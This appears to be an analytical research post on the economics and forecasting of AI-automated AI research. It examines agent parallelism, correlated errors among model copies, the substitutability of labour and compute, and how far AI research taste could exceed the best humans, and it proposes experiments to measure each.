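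Specialised roles also helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026). Agents that had such roles and shared their experience wrote chip programs that ran in 2 to 28 percent less time than those of independent agents. Agents that shared their experience but had no roles did worse than agents with both in all seven comparisons.

These results support Trammell's claim that the useful number of agents depends on how they are organised. But the results don't show how quickly that number rises as organisation improves, and his three cases depend on that rate. To estimate it, researchers could repeat the same experiment with each new generation of coordination tools, using a problem hard enough that the agents don't run out of improvements to make.

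Trammell also suggests studying past improvements in the NanoGPT training contest. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time, but if the later ones help only in combination with the earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. In April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. The next step would be to remove improvements one at a time and in groups, to see which ones depend on others.

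### Copies with the same blind spots

Adding copies of one AI model may help less than adding people because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland halved one of their estimates to account for this loss of diversity.

A standard formula from statistics shows how severe the problem could be. Suppose a laboratory asks N copies to rate a research proposal and averages their ratings. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, the average is as accurate as one from

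N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent raters and a thousand copies are worth 9.9. No number of copies is worth more than ten. Halving the correlation would double that limit.

Shared mistakes do less harm when only the best attempt counts. In the bell-curve model, a correlation of c between attempts multiplies the gain from extra attempts by √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.75 only halves the gain. Copies are therefore better suited to searching for a faster chip program, where a test can identify the best attempt, than to judging which research direction deserves a year of work.

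Agents also become more alike by talking to one another. In one of Wang and colleagues' teams, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Dividing agents into isolated teams slows this convergence, but can't remove a blind spot that every copy acquired in training. To remove that, the laboratory needs researchers trained in different ways. Trammell expects such training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

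Researchers could test this at fairly low cost by asking a hundred copies of a model and a hundred human experts for proposals on the same open problem, then counting the distinct proposals from each group and how many of them worked. Repeating the test with differently trained versions of the model would show how much of the missing diversity a laboratory can restore.

### More labour with the same chips

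Another limitation of the agent experiments is that they added hardware along with agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every new agent its own chip. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents developed control programs for robots, and larger groups found a successful program much sooner, but each new agent came with its own robot. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips does not, so experiments like these probably overstate what extra researchers would add.

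How much a shortage of chips matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can make up for missing compute. If labour (L) and experiment compute (C) start out equally important, a CES function gives

research input = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
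|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | about 330 | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. At any lower elasticity, research input has a ceiling, and progress can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find. The ceiling could still be high enough to allow a period of very fast progress. At an elasticity of 0.83, for example, the laboratory's research input could grow a lot before reaching its limit of 32.

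Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) finds a related result in a model where a laboratory spends a fixed budget on machines and people, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Making the machines 1 percent better speeds up research by 1 percent multiplied by their share of the budget. As machines improve, the laboratory spends less of its budget on them and more on the tasks they can't do, so further improvements help less. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks, a 1 percent improvement speeds up research by 0.5 percent when machines cost as much as people for the same work, but by only 0.09 percent when they are a hundred times as cost-effective.

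In that model, the bottleneck disappears when machines can do every task. Davidson and Halperin likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. A shortage of chips is harder to overcome because AI researchers can't replace chips. They can only make each experiment use less compute or provide more information.

#### Estimates from AI companies

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They inferred it from how the companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay and companies use ten times as much of it per researcher, the elasticity is 1. A larger response implies a higher elasticity.

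The study produced two conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Measuring compute directly gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean extra labour could easily make up for a shortage of chips. Counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models gave an elasticity of about zero, which would make extra labour nearly useless without more chips. The estimates differ because leading models have grown so much. A company has far more compute than it had ten years ago, but a large experiment also takes far more.

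Either estimate could be misleading because the method assumes that companies always choose the cheapest mix of chips and people. Fast-growing companies that are short of both may not be able to.

Greenblatt and Davidson debated the same question in 2025. Greenblatt pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown by three or four. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, labour would have become the only bottleneck by now, and companies would be spending a falling share of their budgets on chips. They plainly aren't. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that the elasticity was at least 0.83 if compute is the right measure. (The AI Futures Model, released later that year, has a median of about 0.87.)

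But Davidson noted that the argument doesn't work if progress depends on experiments close to the size of the leading models. Companies can probably run slightly fewer of those than they could a decade ago, so the balance between them and labour has shifted much less. He thought the best objection to the version based on these large experiments was Greenblatt's thought experiment about a company whose staff think ten times more slowly than people. The staff couldn't keep up with the experiments their existing chips could run, so this version implies that more chips would be worthless to them. Davidson thought more chips would still help, because even slow researchers could set up an automated search through many designs.

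The crux is whether small experiments can replace large ones. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* seemed to think they partly can. They expected that the time experiments take would hold back even a laboratory with abundant AI labour, but thought AI could get much more from the same chips by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and working on methods that don't need large ones. They guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, a range too wide to rule out much of the table above.

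A laboratory could measure the elasticity by varying the number of agents and the number of chips separately on the same research problem. It could also check how many improvements found in small experiments still help at full scale, since a high success rate would favour Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing what people and agents achieve on NanoGPT for the same total spending, including experiment compute. Its first estimate is that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Adding runs that cost the same but split the money differently between agents and chips would show how well one can substitute for the other.

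### The slow company and the fast company

Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of a slow company and a fast one, from the previous section, doesn't require estimating an elasticity. The slow company has the same total chip time as a normal company but a fiftieth of the working time, so it has to fit a year of research into about a week, with the equivalent of 625,000 Nvidia H100 chips per researcher. Most people would expect it to achieve much less than a normal company. By the same reasoning, the fast company, with 50 times the normal staff and working time, should achieve much more.

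If aliens thought 50 times more slowly than people but had as much computing power, they could argue, as sceptics do about AI, that faster researchers would raise their progress only up to a ceiling. They would be wrong, because human laboratories already exceed that ceiling. Someone who expects the fast company to gain little therefore has to explain why the returns to labour run out near the level that human laboratories happen to have reached.

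One possible explanation is that companies have found a good balance between spending on chips and on staff, so losing most of their labour would hurt badly, while adding more would soon leave chips as the bottleneck. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a large difference. Compute in AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012 without making either compute or labour useless, and companies can't simply pay more to get much faster or much better people.

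A reader also objected that current methods suit the current ratio of chips to people. The slow company couldn't complete an ordinary large training run in a week. If it had always faced these limits, it would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of its experimentation, so it would not be so far behind. The reader found it impossible to guess how far behind it would be. This weakens the argument considerably, because the comparison is persuasive only if the slow company's performance is easy to guess. But the fast company would also adapt, and with 50 times the normal working time it could reorganise within weeks.

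Another reader thought a 10-fold speed-up was more likely than Greenblatt and Lifland's 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even with a severe parallelisation exponent of 0.4, multiplying the staff by 50 would help as much as making everyone five times faster. The fast company's researchers are already 50 times faster, so it would keep most of its advantage.

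Returns to research effort could also fall sharply just above today's level of effort. Davidson gave a formula in which progress rises in proportion to research effort at first and then flattens. He didn't believe it, because the flattening would have to start at exactly the right level of effort, and he knew of no other science in which adding researchers had stopped being worthwhile.

The symmetry argument gives good reason to doubt that labour is about to become worthless, but it doesn't help much in estimating whether the fast company would be 5 or 50 times as fast, because it offers no way to measure how steeply returns decline. A laboratory could test part of the argument by giving similar teams the same total chip time over different periods, such as one week and ten weeks. If the one-week teams achieved nearly as much as the ten-week teams, extra working time would be worth less than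 Greenblatt and Lifland suppose.

### Thinking speed and learning speed

Greenblatt's reply to the reader relies on the speed of AI researchers, which also matters more than their number in each of the models compared in the previous section. Those models generally assume that an AI that thinks 50 times faster does everything in research 50 times faster, apart from waiting for experiments. In a discussion with Greenblatt, one commenter objected that research also requires learning. Current AI models can reason perhaps 200 times as fast as people, but the commenter thought they acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next version.

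Suppose a project has eight stages, and each one requires learning methods that researchers invented in the stage before. A person needs five months to learn the methods and one month to use them, so the project takes four years. An AI that thinks 200 times faster can do the month of work in under four hours. But if it has to wait three months for a new version to learn each set of methods, the project still takes about two years, so thinking 200 times faster only doubles the speed of the research.

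Greenblatt answered that such systems would not have fully automated AI research. They might do 98 percent of it, but people would still be better at finding new approaches. He also expects that AI able to do everything within the current approach would be at least adequate at finding major advances, including a way to learn faster.

The commenter disagreed about the definition of full automation. In the example, AI does all of the research without human help, including training its own successors. If full automation means that people are no longer needed, the commenter is right that it could arrive even if AI learns slowly. Greenblatt can choose a stricter definition, but full automation then arrives later, and forecasters can't assume that an AI that meets the looser definition will work at 50 times human speed.

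Evidence suggests that today's agents gain little from working for long periods. On one machine-learning problem, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Making the agent twice as fast would presumably have had a similarly small effect, except while it waited for programs to run. Using the same total time for two agents that shared notes raised the average by 5.4 points. In this case, having more agents helped more than having faster ones, which is the reverse of what the takeoff models assume.

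The agents in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also slowed down in long sessions. One team of agents that kept its history gained only 1.4 percent from another 30 proposals per agent. By contrast, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system kept improving for three days. Its agents began each attempt from scored solutions in a shared database, so the system could accumulate results without any one agent learning much. This partly substitutes for learning, but it helps most when good earlier solutions are also good starting points for later work.

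Some delays would remain even if AI learned quickly. Ord expects every route to better AI to have some minimum time per round of improvement. Automation would shorten the rounds and make growth accelerate, but as the rounds neared that minimum, growth would settle at a fast, constant exponential rate. Trammell makes a similar point about training runs, in which some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory do more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the sequence of calculations within each run.

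This limit may be less strict than it sounds, because AI developers have chosen methods that run well in parallel. Greenblatt guesses that having four times as many chips is currently about as useful as having chips that are three times as fast. Using more chips in parallel helps while a laboratory is adding chips, but in a software intelligence explosion the laboratory would have to take the extra chips from other experiments.

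To measure thinking speed, researchers could run the same agents at different speeds on a long research problem, with the same chips for experiments. To measure learning speed, they could give agents and newly hired people an unfamiliar method, without retraining the model, and compare how much each group improves per project. If the agents learned as much per project as the new staff, thinking faster would also make them learn faster.

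## Whether research quality keeps paying above the best humans

In the models compared earlier, most of the gains after full automation come from higher research quality, on the assumption that each further step in quality is worth as much above the level of the best human as below it. The evidence for that assumption comes from surveys about people, arguments about what minds could do, and a few recent tests of AI.

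### What researchers say about the best researchers

The survey behind AI 2027's estimates of quality had only eight respondents. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as the best rather than the median. The median answers were 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for choosing and interpreting experiments alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else.

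Eight friends of the forecasters are not a representative sample, and they could only guess about the two hypothetical companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland only paraphrase the question they asked, and it is ambiguous. One person might picture copies of a single top researcher, and another a company where every specialist matches the best in their own field. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences, but salaries depend on how hard companies compete for a few famous people as well as on what those people achieve.

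Errors in this gap grow when a model extends it upwards. The AI 2027 forecast squares the gap to estimate the research taste of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). With the assumed gap of 3.25, the SIAR's taste is about 11 times as good as the best person's. If the true gap is 2, it is only 4 times as good, and if the true gap is 5, it is 25 times as good.

The AI Futures Model's developers have since cited a survey of twelve people that bears on whether gains in research taste level off near the top of the human range. From the answers, they calculated how much taste improves per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher, and divided it by the improvement per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, so the respondents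 saw little sign of gains levelling off. The developers advise treating the result with great caution.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would cover only the first third of the distance from the median researcher to a SIAR.

### The argument for large headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. Each median-to-best gap is a factor of 3.25, so a 1,000-fold improvement is almost six gaps above the best person.

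They start from how much human researchers differ in ability. They guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times, and that the company's best researcher has about 3 times the taste of its median one. Most people could hardly do the work at all. Since the differences don't seem to shrink towards the top, it would be a strange coincidence if the best person alive were at the limit of what is possible. This is a good reason to expect some room above the best human, but it doesn't let us estimate how much.

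To estimate the amount, they imagine the population of 1,000 Earths, or a million, and expect that someone in it would have perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best researcher. Whether this is right depends on how value rises at the top end of the distribution. The table compares two rules for a profession of 2 million people. One multiplies value by about 1.5, the AI Futures Model's factor, for every standard deviation. The other multiplies it by 3.25 for every thousandfold improvement in rank, which is Davidson and Houlden's step from the median researcher to the best.

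| Rule | Best of 1,000 Earths, relative to best person alive | Best of a million Earths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gain per standard deviation | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Equal gain per improvement in rank | 3.3 | 11 |

The tenfold figure depends on both a million Earths and the more generous rank rule. With equal gains per standard deviation, it would take more than 10^18 Earths to produce such a person. The survey of twelve slightly favours equal gains per standard deviation, because the rank rule implies a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 instead of 1.01, but twelve guesses can't reliably distinguish the two rules.

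Kokotajlo and Lifland also appeal to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, they suggest, the human limit might be as far above the top geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers. They call this highly speculative. The analogy is weak, because the same reasoning would imply that a human could beat Usain Bolt by as much as Bolt beats an ordinary athlete.

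The last step of the argument relies on AI design rather than human variation. Developers can change an artificial brain's size, architecture and way of learning, so possible minds vary much more widely than human ones. This is convincing as a claim about ability, and programs for chess and Go already play far better than any person. But the value of better research judgement also depends on which experiments are available to choose from.

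Suppose that the values of possible experiments follow a lognormal distribution, and that a researcher picks whichever one looks best. If perfect foresight would typically make the chosen experiment G times as valuable as a random one, a researcher whose predictions have a correlation of c with the truth (on a logarithmic scale) gets

gain over a random choice = G^c

With G at 100 and c at 0.5, the best human gains a factor of 10, and perfect foresight would add another factor of 10. If the best human's c is 0.8, perfect foresight would add only a factor of 2.5. For it to add a factor of 1,000 when the best human's c is 0.5, G would have to be a million. AI could exceed this limit by inventing valuable experiments that no person would have thought of. The case that AI could far surpass the best human depends mainly on how often that would happen.

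### Nine standard deviations above the median

In the AI Futures Model, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median finds ideas about 50 times (3.7³) as valuable as the median researcher's. METR's Thomas Kwa questioned this extrapolation, saying he had no idea whether it was true.

The developers replied that the full model caps taste, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise describes the final stage of takeoff as levelling off at the limits of intelligence. A cap keeps taste from growing forever, but it doesn't settle Kwa's question about nine standard deviations, because no measurement yet shows where the curve bends. If the curve went flat at five standard deviations, the value would never exceed about 8, whereas a limit far above nine would leave the estimate of 50 almost unchanged.

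### Taste as a stock of experience

These arguments all treat taste as a general ability that an AI has more or less of. One reader of the AI Futures Model suggested treating it instead as a stock of lessons from experiments. Researchers learn from experience which kinds of experiment tend to be informative. As the field moves on, its methods differ more from the ones they learned on, and their old lessons become less reliable. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a large stock of lessons at the start, but those would become less reliable too.

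In the simplest version, the stock settles where new lessons replace the ones that go out of date:

stock of taste = lessons per experiment × experiments per doubling of software ÷ share of lessons lost per doubling

If a laboratory learns one lesson from each experiment, runs 1,000 experiments for each doubling of software and loses 20 percent of its lessons in that time, its stock of lessons settles at 5,000. If better taste then lets it double software with only 100 experiments, it learns a tenth as many lessons per doubling, and the stock falls towards 500 unless AI learns ten times as much from each experiment. Very good taste could therefore reduce the experience it depends on. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this effect, because its measure of AI taste depends on effective compute and not on how many experiments the AI has learned from.

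Some evidence suggests that experience matters in this way. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of changes to AI training and use, using over 2,600 records from nine research settings. Giving the models knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could improve the ranking of experiments more than switching to another model or reasoning for longer.

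The lessons also helped in settings other than the ones they came from. When models used them to choose experiments over several rounds, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger with lessons from the same setting and 11.6 percent larger with lessons from other settings. Since lessons from other settings gave almost three-quarters of the benefit, taste may lose value more slowly than the pessimistic version of this view implies. But the settings all belong to present-day AI research, and the methods that AI invents during a takeoff could differ from one another much more.

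### Where more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what else then becomes the limit. Benjamin Jones's model of research bottlenecks gives a limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of research spending, then

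maximum speed-up = 1/(1 − s)²

Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. Infinite intelligence on all the tasks those inputs perform would speed up research by a factor of 2.25, and on half of them by 1.44. If AI also did a quarter of what human researchers now do, the limit would rise to 4, and if it did 90 percent, to 225. The elasticity of 0.5 has some empirical support. Jones and a co-author found about that value for the median of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but they estimated it from differences between people, not from machines.

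Jones expects superintelligence to help enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. AI research has features of both groups because its product is software, but researchers find out what works by running experiments.

Jones's limit applies to research taste if choosing experiments is one task among many, because a laboratory that chooses perfectly must still wait for the results. The limit does not apply in the AI Futures Model, where taste multiplies the value of every experiment. The multiplier is the better description at first, since a laboratory that chooses well needs fewer experiments, but it becomes less plausible at extreme values. A laboratory that once needed 50 experiments to settle a question and now needs one can save little more on that question, and can gain more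 only by asking better questions.

Anthropic points out that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as big as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. It argues from this that AI could speed up research even without great taste. The same pattern is also a reason to expect less from superhuman taste, because the best next step in routine work may be only slightly better than a good one. That reason is weaker if a better researcher would find the rare, large ideas more often.

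### Tests of AI research judgement

In early tests, people rated research ideas from language models and human experts before anyone had tried the ideas. *rTaste* (2026) notes that such ratings can change once someone carries the ideas out. In December 2025, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* compared models' rankings of 38 reinforcement learning papers with how quickly the papers had gathered citations. Citations are a kind of outcome, but they also reflect fashion and the author's fame.

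Several tests in 2026 compared models with researchers more directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because they discussed their judgements in pairs and the models did not, as noted in a comment on *TASTE*. More importantly for takeoff, a test like this cannot detect superhuman taste, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

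Anthropic instead judged research decisions by how the work turned out. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the human did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, it would prefer the April model's suggestions in more than half of all decisions only if more than about two-thirds of those decisions were detours.

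#### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest test to what the takeoff models require. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model scores 2 if it needs half as much experiment compute as the best expert to reach the same result.

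Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

This result is probably still within the human range. Each problem had only about three experts, and the best of three people is typically 0.85 standard deviations above average. On the AI Futures Model's scale, a further factor of 2.3 is about two standard deviations. If the experts were typical researchers, Opus 5.5 would be around 2.8 standard deviations above the median, a little below the one-in-a-thousand researcher.

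Other results suggest that the models are good at a fairly narrow part of research:

- The quality of the final solutions improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months. Opus 5.5's solutions were only 14 percent better than the best expert's, measured from a weak starting solution.
- On four problems, hiding how the solutions would be scored roughly halved the multipliers of the two models tested, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.
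- The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
- None of 540 solutions from models contained a newly invented component.

The last finding is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because it also holds for all of the experts' solutions. With 40 hours of computing, combining known methods was apparently the best strategy for everyone. The test therefore doesn't measure the kind of invention that very large headroom depends on, or the ability to choose a problem. Kwa suspects that coding and taste are two ends of one spectrum, from small-scale to large-scale tasks. If so, these problems are far from the large-scale end.

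More thinking may also improve research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher cost. The range for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect. If the gain is real, it supports Greenblatt's objection that the AI Futures Model leaves out how thinking time affects the choice of experiments.

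#### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. Some error is unavoidable, because rerunning the same experiment gives slightly different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between this unavoidable error and the error from guessing that each score will match the last one. On the current trend, they would close 90 percent of the gap by late 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier, and unlike taste, it has a limit that researchers can measure.

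*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models chose the better of two ideas more often than chance, and tests whether they can also predict scores for 288 ideas. Such tests measure how well AI evaluates experiments that somebody has already proposed, so they can't show the value of an experiment that only a superhuman researcher would propose.

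#### What the results would imply for takeoff

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste improves into Kokotajlo's August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model. The chance that better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trend since December 2025 continues throughout the forecast, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments.

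They also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs all research, algorithmic progress sustains itself when a parameter for the returns to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that parameter between 0.15 and 0.3. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

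Both calculations extend a trend from mostly below the best expert's level to far above it. Only four models in the main comparison scored above 1. Their scores were between 1.3 and 2.3, and their ranges overlap heavily. A curve that stays straight up to 50 and one that levels off at 5 would both fit these points.

### A test that could measure the slope

A better test would first measure the range of human ability by having 100 experts attempt the same problem. Their results would show how much experiment compute the median, 90th-percentile and best researchers each need. At TasteVal's average cost, this would come to about $900,000 per problem.

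A developer would then test a series of its own models, each trained with a known amount of effective compute, ranging from below the human median to as far above the best human as possible. It would measure how much less experiment compute each model needs than the previous one to reach the same result. If the AI Futures Model's median case is right, each tenfold increase in effective compute should cut the experiment compute needed by a factor of 1.8, both within and above the human range. If that factor shrank steadily from model to model, research taste would be approaching a limit.

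The test would need many more problems than TasteVal has. TasteVal's comparison of Opus 5.0 with and without extra thinking used six problems, and the result was uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, distinguishing a factor of 1.8 from 1.4 with some confidence would take around 80. At six attempts per problem and Opus 5.5's average cost, testing each model would cost about $135,000.

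Some of the problems should state only a broad goal, such as making small language models learn faster, and let the researcher choose the approach. The developer should check the results on much larger models, since an idea that works only at small scale would contribute little to a takeoff. To find out how quickly taste goes out of date, the developer could give one model records of experiments on older and newer methods and compare how much each set helps with the newest problems.

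The series would have to continue with each new generation of models, because a steady slope up to three times the best human is only weak evidence about the slope at 50 times.
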